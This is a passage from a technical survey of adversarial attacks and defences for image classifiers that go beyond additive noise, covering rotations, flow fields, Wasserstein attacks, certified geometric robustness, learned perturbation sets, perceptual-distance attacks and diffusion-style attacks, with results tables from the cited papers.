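Cullen and colleagues accept that partial protection is better than none, but they object to how people present and use certificates. Even if researchers write for specialists who know the limits of certificates, the specialists' managers and customers may not know them.

A certificate on a received image can also be more useful than the argument suggests, if the attacker is restricted to the certified family. Suppose the image is certified for γ from 0.39 to 1.82. If an attacker made it by applying some exponent to an original, applying the inverse exponent recovers that original, ignoring rounding. If the attacker's exponent was between 0.55 and 2.56, the certificate covers its inverse, so the original would have received the same label. The label may still be wrong, but gamma correction in that range didn't cause the mistake. Cullen and colleagues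 grant the general point for attackers with a known limit, but a defender can seldom be sure of that limit.

Certified accuracy on a labelled test set counts only correct predictions, so stable mistakes do not raise it. A classifier that always outputs the same label would score 10% on CIFAR-10, no matter how many of its predictions were certified.

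## Moving pixels or shifting intensity between them

A spatial attack moves pixel values to new positions, whereas a colour function changes the values in place. On a 32-by-32 colour image, an attacker chooses three numbers to rotate and shift the whole picture, 2,048 to move every pixel separately, and about 77,000 to split each pixel's intensity among its neighbours. Several models in this area looked robust only because the attacks used to test them searched poorly.

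### Rotations and translations

Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, let the attacker rotate an image by up to 30° either way and then shift it by up to about 10% of its size in each direction. That is 3 pixels on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 24 on their ImageNet photographs. A pixel at (u, v), measured from the centre, moves to:

u′ = u · cos θ − v · sin θ + δu

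v′ = u · sin θ + v · cos θ + δv

The altered image is differentiable with respect to θ, δu and δv, so PGD can search for the worst values. Engstrom and colleagues compared PGD with two methods that need no gradients. One draws ten random transformations and keeps the worst. The other tries all 775 combinations of 31 angles, 5 horizontal shifts and 5 vertical shifts. The table gives the accuracy of networks with ordinary training.

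| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.3% | 92.6% | 76.0% |
| PGD, 200 steps | 79.8% | 62.7% | 63.1% |
| Worst of 10 random tries | 73.3% | 20.1% | 47.8% |
| Grid search | 26.0% | 2.8% | 31.4% |

Ten random guesses at the angle and shift beat 200 gradient steps on all three datasets. When Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss against the angle and shift, they found many low peaks and, on MNIST, large flat areas as well. PGD climbs the nearest peak and stops. Additive noise also has many peaks, but they tend to be about equally high, so it matters little which one PGD reaches. With only three parameters, the attacker can also try every point on a grid. This is impossible for additive noise, because a grid with only two values for each number in a CIFAR-10 image would have 2^3,072 points.

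Random guessing works because many images are misclassified under a lot of different transformations. If a fifth of the transformations in the grid fool the classifier, the chance that ten random tries all miss is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%.

A grid can still miss an angle between its points. *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019) tested a finer grid of 7,500 transformations, which lowered accuracy only slightly further. Engstrom and colleagues also tested images with a wide black border, so that nothing was cut off. Grid search still reduced accuracy to 6.6% on CIFAR-10 and 15.4% on ImageNet, so the errors don't come from parts of the picture moving out of view.

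A full grid search on every training image would make training take hundreds of times as long. Engstrom and colleagues instead trained on the worst of ten random transformations, which takes about six times as long as ordinary training. The table compares this method with training on random rotations and shifts and with adversarial training on L-infinity noise.

| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, grid | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, grid |
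|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.6% | 2.8% | 76.0% | 31.4% |
| L-infinity noise | 80.2% | 6.0% | – | – |
| Random transformations | 90.0% | 58.9% | 66.0% | 32.9% |
| Worst of 10 | 91.3% | 69.2% | 76.1% | 52.8% |

On CIFAR-10, training on random transformations provides most of the gain. On ImageNet, it barely helps and lowers clean accuracy by ten points, while training on the worst of ten transformations raises accuracy under attack by 21 points without lowering clean accuracy.

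L-infinity training gives almost no protection, and on MNIST it leaves the classifier less accurate than ordinary training does. Under grid search, the L-infinity-trained digit classifier had 1.2% accuracy, compared with 26.0% after ordinary training. Under shifts alone, its accuracy was 34.1%, compared with 89.8% after ordinary training.

The defender can improve accuracy further by classifying several copies of the image, each with a small random rotation and shift, and outputting the most common label. This voting resembles randomised smoothing but has no proof of robustness. Together with worst-of-10 training, it raised accuracy under grid search to 82% on CIFAR-10 and 56% on ImageNet.

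### Flow fields

Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples*, gave every pixel its own displacement. Their attack, stAdv, chooses a pair (Δu, Δv) for each pixel of the new image, which says how far away in the original to fetch its value. All the pairs together form a flow field. The place (u, v) usually falls between four pixels, so the attack takes a weighted average of them (bilinear interpolation):

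x′ = Σ x_q · (1 − |u − u_q|) · (1 − |v − v_q|), over the four pixels q around (u, v)

Suppose a pixel takes its value from (10.3, 5.6). The four neighbours are at (10, 5), (11, 5), (10, 6) and (11, 6), and their weights are 0.28, 0.12, 0.42 and 0.18. If their values are 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and 1, the pixel's new value is 0.62.

A small change in u changes this value in proportion to the difference between the left and right neighbours. In a patch of even colour the neighbours are equal, so moving pixels there doesn't change the image. This fits Xiao and colleagues' flow fields, which were largest along the edges of objects.

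If each pixel moved independently, the picture would look scrambled. The attack therefore minimises a sum of two terms, where t is the wrong label that the attacker wants:

max( highest score of any other label − score of t, 0 ) + τ · L_flow

L_flow = Σ √( (Δu_p − Δu_q)² + (Δv_p − Δv_q)² ), over all pairs of adjacent pixels p and q

The first term drops to zero once t has the highest score. L_flow penalises neighbouring pixels that move differently. Sliding the whole picture sideways adds nothing to L_flow, because every pixel has the same displacement.

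With τ = 0.05, stAdv made three MNIST networks output the target label for at least 99.9% of images, and two CIFAR-10 networks do so for 99.6% and 98.8%. The next table gives success rates against networks trained on PGD noise. The additive attacks were limited to L-infinity changes of at most 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

| Network | FGSM | Carlini and Wagner | stAdv |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, model A | 4.4% | 3.0% | 48.4% |
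| MNIST, model B | 9.0% | 3.0% | 49.8% |
| MNIST, model C | 2.1% | 1.0% | 28.1% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-32 | 22.8% | 21.4% | 49.2% |
| CIFAR-10, wide ResNet-34 | 14.9% | 13.9% | 31.6% |

Additive training clearly leaves a gap, but the gap is smaller than the table suggests. The additive attacks had to stay within the budget the networks had trained on, while stAdv has a penalty but no budget, so it can bend an image as far as necessary to fool the network. Additive training does help somewhat, as it did against the spatial attack in Laidlaw and Feizi's tests.

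stAdv has no budget, so the case for it depends on whether people notice the change. Xiao and colleagues showed 93 people an original photograph and its altered version side by side for two seconds and asked which looked more realistic. They picked the altered one 47% of the time, close to the 50% expected if they could not tell. But the photographs were 299 by 299 pixels, and by the researchers' own measure, the average displacement was about 250 times as large on MNIST digits. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether people would notice the changes to digits.

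Simple blurring does not undo the attack. A 3-by-3 averaging filter restored accuracy on altered CIFAR-10 images to only 45–50%, and an attacker who treated the filter as part of the network again succeeded nearly every time.

### The cost of moving intensity

A flow field copies values, so it can change the total brightness. If two pixels of the new image fetch their value from the same white pixel, there are now two white pixels. Wong, Schmidt and Kolter (2019), in *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations*, instead treat brightness like sand, which the attacker can move but not create. The Wasserstein distance between two images is the least work needed to turn one into the other:

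W(x, x′) = minimum of Σ Π_ij · C_ij, where Σ_j Π_ij = x_i and Σ_i Π_ij = x′_j

The transport plan Π lists how much intensity goes from each pixel i to each pixel j, and C_ij is the distance between them in pixels. Under the two conditions, the amounts sent from each pixel, including any that stays there, add up to its intensity in the old image, and the amounts arriving at each pixel add up to its intensity in the new image.

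If a row of ten pixels is black except for one white pixel, and that pixel moves one place to the right, the plan moves an intensity of 1 over a distance of 1, so the cost is 1. Two pixels have changed completely, so the L-infinity change is also 1, the largest possible.

In a row of ten grey pixels with value 0.5, darkening the left five by 0.05 and brightening the right five by 0.05 gives an L-infinity change of only 0.05. But a total intensity of 0.25 has to move five places on average, so the Wasserstein distance is 1.25, which is larger than for moving the white pixel.

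To compare images, Wong and colleagues divide each one by its total intensity. With a radius of 0.1, the attacker can then move 10% of the intensity by one pixel, or 5% by two. The three-pixel classifier, with x = (0.5, 0.4, 0.6) and the score 2.1 − 2x₁ + x₂ − 2x₃ = 0.3, is again easy to certify. The most harmful change moves intensity from the middle pixel to a neighbour, which lowers the score by three times the amount moved. To change the label, the attacker must move more than 0.1, or 6.7% of the total of 1.5, so no radius below 0.067 is enough. A flow field can't change the label at all, because it keeps pixel values within their original range of 0.4 to 0.6, while transport can push them outside it.

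### Projected Sinkhorn iterations

Wong and colleagues attack with PGD. Each gradient step produces an image that may lie outside the Wasserstein ball, so the attacker then projects it to the closest image inside. Clipping is enough to do this for L-infinity noise, but projecting onto the Wasserstein ball requires solving for the closest image and a whole transport plan together. For one colour channel of a 32-by-32 image, that plan has over a million entries.

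They make this manageable in two ways. Intensity may move only within a 5-by-5 square around its starting pixel, which leaves 25 entries per pixel. They also add an entropy term to the quantity that the projection minimises:

½ ‖w − z‖² + (1/λ) · Σ Π_ij log Π_ij

The entropy term favours plans that spread intensity over many destinations. In return, the best plan has a simple form:

Π_ij = a_i · exp(−ψ C_ij − 1) · b_j

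The algorithm, a variant of Sinkhorn's method for scaling matrices, repeats three updates:

1. It rescales the factors a so that the intensity leaving each pixel matches the original image.
2. It rescales the factors b so that the intensity arriving at each pixel matches the current estimate of z.
3. It adjusts ψ, which acts as a price on distance. If the plan costs more than the budget allows, ψ goes up.

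On CIFAR-10, it typically converged in 30 to 40 rounds. The table gives the results at a radius of 0.1. The certified network came from earlier work and has a proof of robustness to L-infinity noise of up to 2/255.

| CIFAR-10 network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.7% | 3% |
| Certified against L-infinity noise | 66.3% | 61% |
| Adversarial training on Wasserstein changes | 80.7% | 76% |

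Adversarial training seemed to solve most of the problem, because attacks then lowered accuracy by less than five points, to 76%. Better attacks later pushed accuracy below that.

The radius is also small compared with the changes that motivated the method. Shifting a whole image by one pixel moves all of its intensity by one pixel, so if nothing leaves the frame, the distance is 1, which is ten times the radius.

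### Errors in the definition and the attack

In *Improved Image Wasserstein Attacks and Defenses*, Hu, Salman and colleagues (2020) found that the published definition of Wasserstein distance between images ignores brightness. It divides each image by its total intensity, so the distance between a picture and a dimmed copy is zero. When they divided the pixel values of every MNIST test image by 30, Wong and colleagues' trained network misclassified 86% of the images. Hu and colleagues therefore require the altered image to keep the original's total intensity.

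They also found that the original attack can move an image back out of the Wasserstein ball when it clips pixel values to the range from 0 to 1 after projecting. This hardly mattered at first, because the attack often used less than half of its budget. With a stronger attack, the clipped images exceeded the budget by 50% on average. Hu and colleagues added a limit on each pixel to the projection, so no clipping is needed.

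Most of the extra strength came from a different gradient step. Wong and colleagues used the sign of the gradient, as FGSM does. Hu and colleagues took larger steps and made them proportional to the gradient. They state budgets as the radius times the number of pixels. At 100, which is a radius of 0.13 on MNIST, the accuracy of Wong and colleagues' trained networks was:

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
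|---|---|---|
| Original | 94% | 82% |
| Larger steps | 88% | 55% |
| Larger steps, proportional to the gradient | 39% | 20% |

Hu and colleagues then trained new networks against the stronger attack. These networks kept 81% accuracy on MNIST and 52% on CIFAR-10 at the same budget. The CIFAR-10 result may overstate their robustness, because the attack had probably stalled. Accuracy fell to 43% at a budget of 200 and was still 43% at 1,600, although an eightfold increase in the budget should let an attacker find more errors.

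Wasserstein training did not make their networks better at handling shifted images. On CIFAR-10 images shifted by 10% of their width, the Wasserstein-trained network had 84.0% accuracy, compared with 94.5% for an ordinary one. The Wasserstein-trained network did much better on slightly blurred images, at 69.5% compared with 35.1%, which makes sense because blurring moves intensity only a short way.

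### Exact projection and Frank–Wolfe steps

Wu, Wang and Yu (2020), in *Stronger and Faster Wasserstein Adversarial Attacks*, traced the weakness to the projection. They took two random images 0.797 apart and projected one onto a ball of radius 1 around the other. The image was already inside the ball, so it should not have moved, but the Sinkhorn projection pulled it to a distance between 0.356 and 0.555, depending on the weight of the entropy term. In an attack, this undoes part of every gradient step, and with small steps the image never gets far from the original. Reducing the weight of the entropy term helps, but the algorithm fails numerically below a certain weight.

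Wu and colleagues have the attacker optimize the transport plan instead of the pixels. Each pixel in the new image is the sum of the intensity that arrives there, and the budget is a single linear limit on the plan. To project a plan exactly, their algorithm picks a trial penalty on distance, solves for each pixel's outgoing intensity separately, and checks whether the resulting plan is within budget. If the plan is over budget, the algorithm raises the penalty, and otherwise it lowers it. Halving the range of possible penalties each time gives an accurate answer in about 15 rounds.

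Their other attack avoids projection with the Frank–Wolfe method. At each step, the attacker finds the affordable plan that would raise the loss most if the loss were a straight-line function, and moves part of the way towards it:

Π ← (1 − η) · Π + η · Π̂, with η = 2/(t + 1) at step t

A weighted average of two plans within the transport limit is also within it, so the attack never leaves the ball. A small entropy term remains in the search for Π̂, but it does much less harm there.

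In the next table, the Sinkhorn column uses Wong and colleagues' original settings, and the last column gives the lower of the accuracies under the two new attacks. Wu and colleagues also corrected their altered images to keep all pixel values between 0 and 1.

| Network | Radius | Sinkhorn attack | New attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 0.005 | 85.7% | 3.4% |
| CIFAR-10, trained on Sinkhorn attack | 0.005 | 81.5% | 41.2% |
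| CIFAR-10, trained on Frank–Wolfe attack | 0.005 | 81.8% | 56.8% |
| MNIST, ordinary training | 0.5 | 40.1% | 0.0% |
| MNIST, trained on Sinkhorn attack | 0.5 | 86.5% | 0.6% |
| MNIST, trained on Frank–Wolfe attack | 0.5 | 90.5% | 59.7% |

Even with the entropy term as small as possible, the Sinkhorn attack left the ordinary CIFAR-10 network with 65.6% accuracy. The new attacks do as much damage at a radius of 0.005 as Wong and colleagues reported at 0.1, a radius twenty times as large. Every change allowed at 0.005 is also allowed at 0.1, so the accuracy of their trained network, which they reported as 76%, is at most about 41%.

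On MNIST, at a radius of 0.1, an attack using exact projection left the ordinary network at 63.4% accuracy and the Sinkhorn-trained one at 1.1%. Training against the weak Sinkhorn attack had taught the network to resist that attack but made it more vulnerable to a stronger one.

High accuracy under attack may therefore only show that a weak optimiser failed to find adversarial examples. One simple check is whether accuracy rises with the attack budget. True robust accuracy can't rise, because a larger budget allows every change that a smaller one does. The Frank–Wolfe attack failed this check against the Sinkhorn-trained MNIST network, where accuracy rose from 4.8% at a radius of 0.1 to 39.6% at 0.5. Before the correction for the pixel range, accuracy had fallen from 0.8% to 0.0%, so the correction caused the rise. Exact projection gave accuracies of 1.1% and 0.6%, which showed that the network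 had almost no robustness.

Poor optimisation also misled researchers about what these attacks look like. Wong and colleagues saw that the changes follow the object's outlines and took this to be a property of Wasserstein attacks. Wu and colleagues attribute the outlines to the entropy term, which spreads intensity evenly around each pixel. These movements cancel out in flat regions but not at edges, so the outlines appear. When the entropy term is small or absent, the attacks move only a few pixels.

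### Certificates for rotations and camera movement

No grid search covers the angles between its points. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), in *Certified geometric robustness*, describe how to close these gaps with a method called DeepG, and then speed it up. As an image rotates through a range of angles, each pixel's value follows a curve. DeepG encloses that curve between two straight lines:

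1. It samples the curve at several angles and fits one line just below the samples and another just above.
2. It computes a limit on how fast the gap between the curve and each line can change.
3. It moves the lines apart by as much as the curve could stray between samples. If the limit is 0.1 per degree and the samples are 0.2° apart, every angle is within 0.1° of a sample, so a margin of 0.01 is enough.
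4. It passes the lines through the network layer by layer, to get a lower bound on the right label's score and an upper bound on every other score. If the right label wins even then, the image has a certificate for the whole range of angles.

Sloping lines work better than a fixed minimum and maximum for each pixel because they capture how the pixels change together. With fixed limits, one pixel could take its value from a rotation of −5° while its neighbour takes one from +5°, so the proof would have to cover pictures that no rotation produces.

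DeepG solves a separate optimisation problem for each pixel and then refines its bounds by repeated splitting. Super-DeepG, by Cohen and colleagues, replaces both with formulas that a graphics processor can evaluate in parallel, and it is up to 526 times as fast. It also handles scaling, shearing and translation, and it certified images for TinyImageNet classifiers that had no special training for such changes.

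When a camera moves, nearer parts of the scene shift further in the picture than distant ones, so the change is more than a rotation. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (Durand, Gariel and colleagues, 2026) extends this kind of proof to a moving camera viewing a flat surface, such as a road sign or a runway. A pixel's position in the original image is then a fraction with the depth in its denominator. If the depth could reach zero, the position would jump and the limit on its rate of change would no longer hold, so the proof has to account for that case.

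Durand and colleagues' bounds on pixel values are up to 7% tighter than those of earlier work. They found some networks systematically weak against camera movement on benchmarks from VNN-COMP, a competition for programs that verify neural networks. A classifier that judges whether a runway is visible was also vulnerable. The proofs assume that nothing blocks the view of the surface as the camera moves. The scene need not be flat if the camera only turns on the spot.

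### Certificates for flow fields and Wasserstein changes

The interpolation formula gives a simple way to certify a network against flow fields. If no pixel can take its value from more than one pixel away horizontally or vertically, its new value must lie between the smallest and largest values in the 3-by-3 block around it. A verifier can take these ranges as its input. The ranges are narrow in a clear sky, but they cover the whole scale at a sharp edge between black and white. They also leave out the requirement that neighbouring pixels move together, so a network would have to be very robust to pass.

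Per-pixel ranges are useless for Wasserstein changes, as Wong and colleagues explain. A 32-by-32 colour image with an average value of 0.5 has a total intensity of 1,536. A radius of 0.005 lets the attacker move 7.7 units of intensity by one pixel, and filling or emptying any single pixel takes at most about one unit. Every pixel can therefore reach both black and white, though not all of them at once. The ranges don't account for this shared budget, so they allow every possible image.

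Randomised smoothing needs no such ranges, and Hu and colleagues cite a 2019 method by Levine and Feizi that uses it to certify against Wasserstein changes. An ordinary L2 certificate also gives some protection against them. Moving intensity to another pixel uses up at least that much of the budget, so an attacker with a budget of δ units can remove at most δ in total from some pixels and add at most δ in total to others. The L2 length of the change is then at most √2 · δ. An L2 certificate of 0.5, the usual budget on CIFAR-10, covers 0.35 units, or a Wasserstein radius of 0.00023 for the image above. That is about a twentieth of the radius at which Wu and colleagues reduced an ordinary network to 3.4% accuracy.

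## Sets of changes learned from data or bounded by a perceptual distance

Rotations, gamma curves and transport plans have formulas, but nobody can write down exactly how evening light changes a room. It is easier to photograph the room before and after the light changes. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, learned the function f from pairs of original and altered images. Another way to avoid writing a formula is to let every pixel change, as in an additive attack, but replace the norm with a distance that follows human perception more closely.

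### A generator trained on pairs

Wong and Kolter's generator is a conditional variational autoencoder. It describes each change by a list of numbers, the code, and consists of three networks trained together:

1. The encoder receives both images of a pair and outputs a mean and a spread for the code.
2. The decoder, g, receives the original image and a code drawn from that distribution, and tries to reproduce the altered image.
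3. The prior network receives only the original, x, and outputs its own mean μ(x) and spread σ(x). A penalty pulls the encoder's distribution towards this one.

The attacker then needs only the decoder and the prior network. The perturbation family and its budget are:

x′ = g( μ(x) + σ(x) · u, x ), with ‖u‖₂ ≤ ε

The attack is ordinary L2 PGD on u, with gradients passing through the classifier and the decoder. The training penalty keeps the codes of real changes near μ(x), so a ball of moderate radius can contain them. Wong and Kolter choose the smallest ball that contains the encoder's mean code for every pair in a validation set.

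Wong and Kolter prove that if training makes both the reconstruction error and the penalty small, the ball contains a close copy of the altered image. The proof does not rule out other, unrealistic images in the ball. Training lowers an average error, but an attacker looks for the worst point. Wong and Kolter illustrate this with a function that is zero except for a spike of height 10 and width 0.02, whose average is at most 0.1.

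The fit of the learned set can be checked on MNIST, where the true set of changes is known. For digits that were rotated, rescaled and moved, the closest image in the learned set had an average error of 0.11, compared with 0.54 for a random image from the set. For L-infinity noise, the closest image was hardly better than a random one (0.27 compared with 0.32), because independent noise has no pattern for a generator to learn.

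### Corruptions and lighting

The first large test used CIFAR-10 with 12 simulated corruptions at their strongest setting, including blur, snow, fog and JPEG compression. The table gives accuracy on these corruptions, on three others absent from training, and under an attack that searches the learned set. A radius of 3.9 covers half of the codes and 10.2 covers three quarters. Adversarial training used the full radius of 28.

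| Training | Clean | Corrupted | New corruptions | Attack, radius 3.9 | Attack, radius 10.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 67.0% | 68.1% | 17.8% | 10.1% |
| L-infinity noise | 89.7% | 71.2% | 80.3% | 50.7% | 23.6% |
| The corrupted images | 90.6% | 87.7% | 85.0% | 37.2% | 17.8% |
| Random samples from the generator | 94.5% | 90.5% | 89.6% | 63.3% | 43.4% |
| Adversarial samples from the generator | 94.6% | 90.3% | 89.9% | 66.1% | 55.6% |

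Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by only 0.6 points. Random samples from the generator provided most of the robustness at the smaller radius, and the adversarial search mattered more at the larger radius.

The last two columns favour networks trained with the generator, because the attack uses the same generator. The tests on corrupted images do not have this bias. In those tests, adversarial training was 2.6 points better than training on the corrupted images themselves, and 4.9 points better on the new corruptions.

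The radius also determines which corruptions an attacker can use. At a radius of 5, the set contains all the motion blur, defocus blur and JPEG compression but leaves out snow, frost and fog. The 66.1% is therefore little evidence about performance under weather corruptions. Wong and Kolter give no CIFAR-10 result for the full radius.

The lighting experiments used photographs of about a thousand scenes, each taken under 25 different lights. The network labels every pixel with a material, such as fabric or plastic. When trained under a single light, it labelled 37.2% of pixels correctly on the test photographs and 14.9% under attack at the full radius. Training under all 25 lights raised these figures to 45.2% and 27.1%. Adversarial training with the generator gave 41.7% and 35.4%, which is 3.5 points lower than training under all 25 lights without an attack but 8.3 points higher under attack.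 At the full radius, the attack casts dark shadows that obscure objects, so some of the errors may be unavoidable.

Randomised smoothing also works on u. With the strongest noise they tried on CIFAR-10, Wong and Kolter reached a clean accuracy of 86.7% and certified 39.4% of images at radius 3.9 and none at radius 10.2. These certificates cover only images the decoder produces, so a real foggy photograph that the decoder only approximates has no certificate. The same limit applies to training, because the learned set depends on which changes the pairs show and how well the decoder reproduces them. Covering raindrops on a lens, for example, would probably require collecting new pairs.

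### A distance computed by a network

A perceptual distance requires no examples of the attack. The most common one in this research is LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity), which compares the activations that two images produce inside a neural network. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (2018) found that comparing these activations matched human judgements of similarity much better than older measures did, including structural similarity (SSIM). This was true for several architectures and even for networks trained without labels.

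Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, use a version without the weights that the original fits to human judgements:

d(x, x′) = ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖₂

Here φ(x) lists the activations of several layers, after scaling the activations at each position to a length of 1 and dividing them by the square root of the number of positions in the layer. Suppose a layer has two positions, and the activations at the first change from (3, 4) to (4, 3). Scaling turns these into (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), which are 0.283 apart. If the second position stays the same, the distance is 0.283/√2 = 0.2. Doubling every activation instead would give a distance of zero.

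The limit d ≤ ε has no simple projection formula, so Laidlaw and colleagues developed two attacks. Perceptual PGD (PPGD) uses the fact that a small change δ alters φ by about Jδ, where J is the matrix of derivatives. For a given distance, the step that raises the loss most is proportional to:

(JᵀJ)⁻¹ · g, where g is the gradient of the loss

In the three-pixel example, g is (2, −1, 2). If each pixel affected a separate feature, and the first feature reacted twice as strongly as the others, the step would be proportional to (0.5, −1, 2). The attacker would change the first pixel least, because changing it increases the distance most. For a real network, J is far too large to invert, so PPGD approximates the step and then projects the image back into the allowed set.

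The second attack, the Lagrangian perceptual attack (LPA), turns the limit into a penalty and maximises:

loss − λ · max(0, d(x, x′) − ε)

If the result is too far from the original, the attacker multiplies λ by ten and tries again, and projects only at the end.

### Perceptual adversarial training

Perceptual adversarial training uses a faster version of LPA as its inner attack. The perceptual distance can come from the classifier's own features or from AlexNet, an older image classifier. The next table shows results for ResNet-50 networks on 100 classes of ImageNet. The JPEG attack adds noise to the frequency values that JPEG files use to store a picture. The spatial attack is stAdv and the recolouring attack is ReColorAdv. Union accuracy is the share of images that the network classifies correctly under all five attacks listed before that column. After ordinary training, the network had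 89.1% clean accuracy, but its accuracy was 2.4% under the recolouring attack and 0% under the other attacks.

| Training | Clean | L-infinity | L2 | JPEG | Spatial | Recolouring | Union | LPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity noise | 81.7% | 55.7% | 3.7% | 10.8% | 4.6% | 37.5% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| L2 noise | 75.3% | 46.1% | 41.0% | 56.6% | 22.8% | 31.2% | 12.3% | 0.5% |
| Perceptual, own features | 72.6% | 45.0% | 37.7% | 53.0% | 51.3% | 45.1% | 32.5% | 2.4% |
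| Perceptual, AlexNet | 75.7% | 46.8% | 41.0% | 55.9% | 39.0% | 40.8% | 25.5% | 1.6% |

The perceptually trained networks trained on none of the five attacks, yet their union accuracy was more than twice that of any other network. L2 training did about as well as perceptual training against the L-infinity, L2 and JPEG attacks. Perceptual training did better against the spatial and recolouring attacks, which move an image a large distance in L2 but not in LPIPS.

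On CIFAR-10, Laidlaw and colleagues also trained a network on the worst of four attacks for each image. It reached 21.4% union accuracy and 84.0% clean accuracy. Perceptual training with the classifier's own features reached 21.9% union accuracy and 82.4% clean accuracy, in a quarter of the time and without using any of the four attacks. When they used AlexNet to measure perceptual distance and allowed a larger perturbation budget during training, union accuracy rose to 27.8% and clean accuracy fell to 71.6%.

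Accuracy against LPA was at most 2.4% on ImageNet and 9.8% on CIFAR-10. Perceptual training thus gives useful resistance to several narrower attacks but little to the full set of changes it was designed for.

### Attacking the measure

LPIPS is also a neural network, so an attacker who optimises against it may find images that are close under LPIPS but look different to people. Laidlaw and colleagues' human study offers some evidence of this. Online workers saw an original and an altered photograph for one second each, separated by a short blank, and said whether they were the same. They were also shown identical pairs, and called 4.1% of them "different". In the table, "success" is the attack's success rate against a network trained to resist that attack.

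| Attack | Budget | Pairs called "different" | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 4/255 | 11% | 44.3% |
| L2 | 4.7 | 12% | 59.0% |
| Spatial | 0.05 | 17% | 34.7% |
| Recolouring | 0.06 | 42% | 30.8% |
| PPGD | 0.5 | 9% | 68.6% |
| LPA | 0.5 | 27% | 98.4% |

With the same LPIPS budget, people noticed LPA's changes three times as often as PPGD's. PPGD needed a budget of 1 for its changes to be about as visible, with people noticing them 25% of the time. LPA, the better attack, may use more of its budget, exploit errors in LPIPS, or both. ReColorAdv's result is relevant to the earlier claim that its changes are imperceptible, because it was tested at 0.06, the limit that Laidlaw and Feizi used.

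Across all the attacks and budgets, the average AlexNet distance correlated strongly with how often people noticed a change (r = 0.94). This supports LPIPS as a rough guide for comparing kinds of attack, but it does not show that the distance is reliable for a single image optimised against it.

The results also depend on which network measures the perceptual distance. Under LPA, one perceptually trained classifier kept 39.6% accuracy when the distance was measured with its own features, and 2.4% when it was measured with AlexNet's. Laidlaw and colleagues set the two distance budgets to be roughly comparable, and each figure is the lower of the accuracies under two projection methods. When the distance is measured with the classifier's own features, the attacker has to change the classifier's output while barely changing those features, which is difficult because the output is computed from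 them.

### Diffusion steps without a diffusion model

Unrestricted attacks set no fixed limit on pixel changes and require only that the picture look believable. Many recent ones use diffusion models, which turn noise into images step by step. Defenders also use these models for purification. DiffAttack, for example, alters a diffusion model's internal representation of a photograph.

Li, He and colleagues (2025), in *AdvAD*, kept the step-by-step procedure and dropped the model. The attacker first mixes the image with a known noise pattern. Removing exactly that noise over 1,000 steps would return the original. At each step, the attacker instead does the following:

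1. Works out which final image the current noise estimate would lead to.
2. Computes the gradient of log(1 − p), where p is the probability that the classifier gives to the right label for that image.
3. Uses this gradient to shift the noise estimate slightly, and clips the estimate so that it stays near the original noise.

Li and colleagues prove that AdvAD's output is the original image plus a weighted sum of the shifts, and that no pixel value changes by more than a chosen limit, 8/255 by default. AdvAD is therefore an additive norm-bounded attack with an unusual sequence of steps. Its gradient shrinks as p approaches zero, so the attack nearly stops once the classifier is fooled, whereas the sign step in PGD always has its full size.

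The table shows attacks using 1,000 photographs on a ResNet-50 with ordinary training. The SSAH attack hides its changes in fine detail. MUSIQ scores image quality automatically without using the original image, and higher scores are better.

| Attack | Success | L2 change | SSIM | MUSIQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 98.6% | 8.17 | 0.883 | 52.2 |
| DiffAttack | 96.6% | 30.51 | 0.675 | 55.7 |
| DiffPGD (uses a diffusion model) | 92.1% | 11.43 | 0.890 | 55.1 |
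| SSAH | 99.7% | 2.65 | 0.991 | 55.5 |
| AdvAD | 99.7% | 1.06 | 0.998 | 56.4 |

The comparison with PGD exaggerates AdvAD's advantage, because PGD is designed to raise the loss rather than keep the change small. SSAH is a fairer comparison, and AdvAD's changes were still less than half as large as SSAH's. With a limit of 1/255, which lets each value change by one step, AdvAD fooled the network on 87.4% of photographs. AdvAD took 2,201 seconds on the whole set, compared with 25 seconds for PGD.

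### Noise that follows the image's spectrum

IFAP, which Masatomo Yoshida and Masahiro Okuda published in December 2025, also adds noise but controls the noise's texture. According to Doshisha University's *Stress-Testing AI Vision Systems* (2026), ordinary adversarial noise often looks grainy because it does not match the picture's textures, and filters for unusual frequencies can detect it.

IFAP computes noise from the classifier's gradients and converts it with the discrete cosine transform, which describes an image as a sum of wave patterns from coarse to fine. It then scales the noise at each frequency to follow the image's spectrum. A picture of a clear sky would get mostly smooth noise, while one of woven cloth would get more fine-grained noise. Earlier methods applied the same frequency filter to every image.

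Yoshida and Okuda found that IFAP preserved structure and texture better than existing attacks and was more robust to JPEG compression and blurring, while still fooling a range of networks. One of their measures, frequency cosine similarity, compares the spectrum of the noise with that of the image. Because IFAP directly forces the two spectra to match, a high score is not independent evidence that people would overlook the noise.

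### DASH

Nafi, Rahaman and colleagues (2025), in *DASH*, built a stronger attack entirely from existing norm-based ones. Each stage runs ten attacks on the current image, including FGSM, PGD and Carlini and Wagner's attack (CW), and also keeps an unchanged copy. It outputs a weighted average of the 11 images, which the next stage takes as its input. The main version has three stages and so only 33 weights, which the attacker learns from a set of images by minimising:

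1.3 · (probability of the right label) + 1.0 · (1 − SSIM)

The targets were networks trained to resist attacks. The table shows average success over five conditions: the attacked image itself, and that image after each of four clean-up methods, such as JPEG compression. AutoAttack is a suite of four strong attacks.

| Attack | CIFAR-100, success | CIFAR-100, SSIM | ImageNet, success | ImageNet, SSIM |
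|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvAD | 79.1% | 0.832 | 87.9% | 0.713 |
| DiffAttack | 77.2% | 0.912 | 89.2% | 0.892 |
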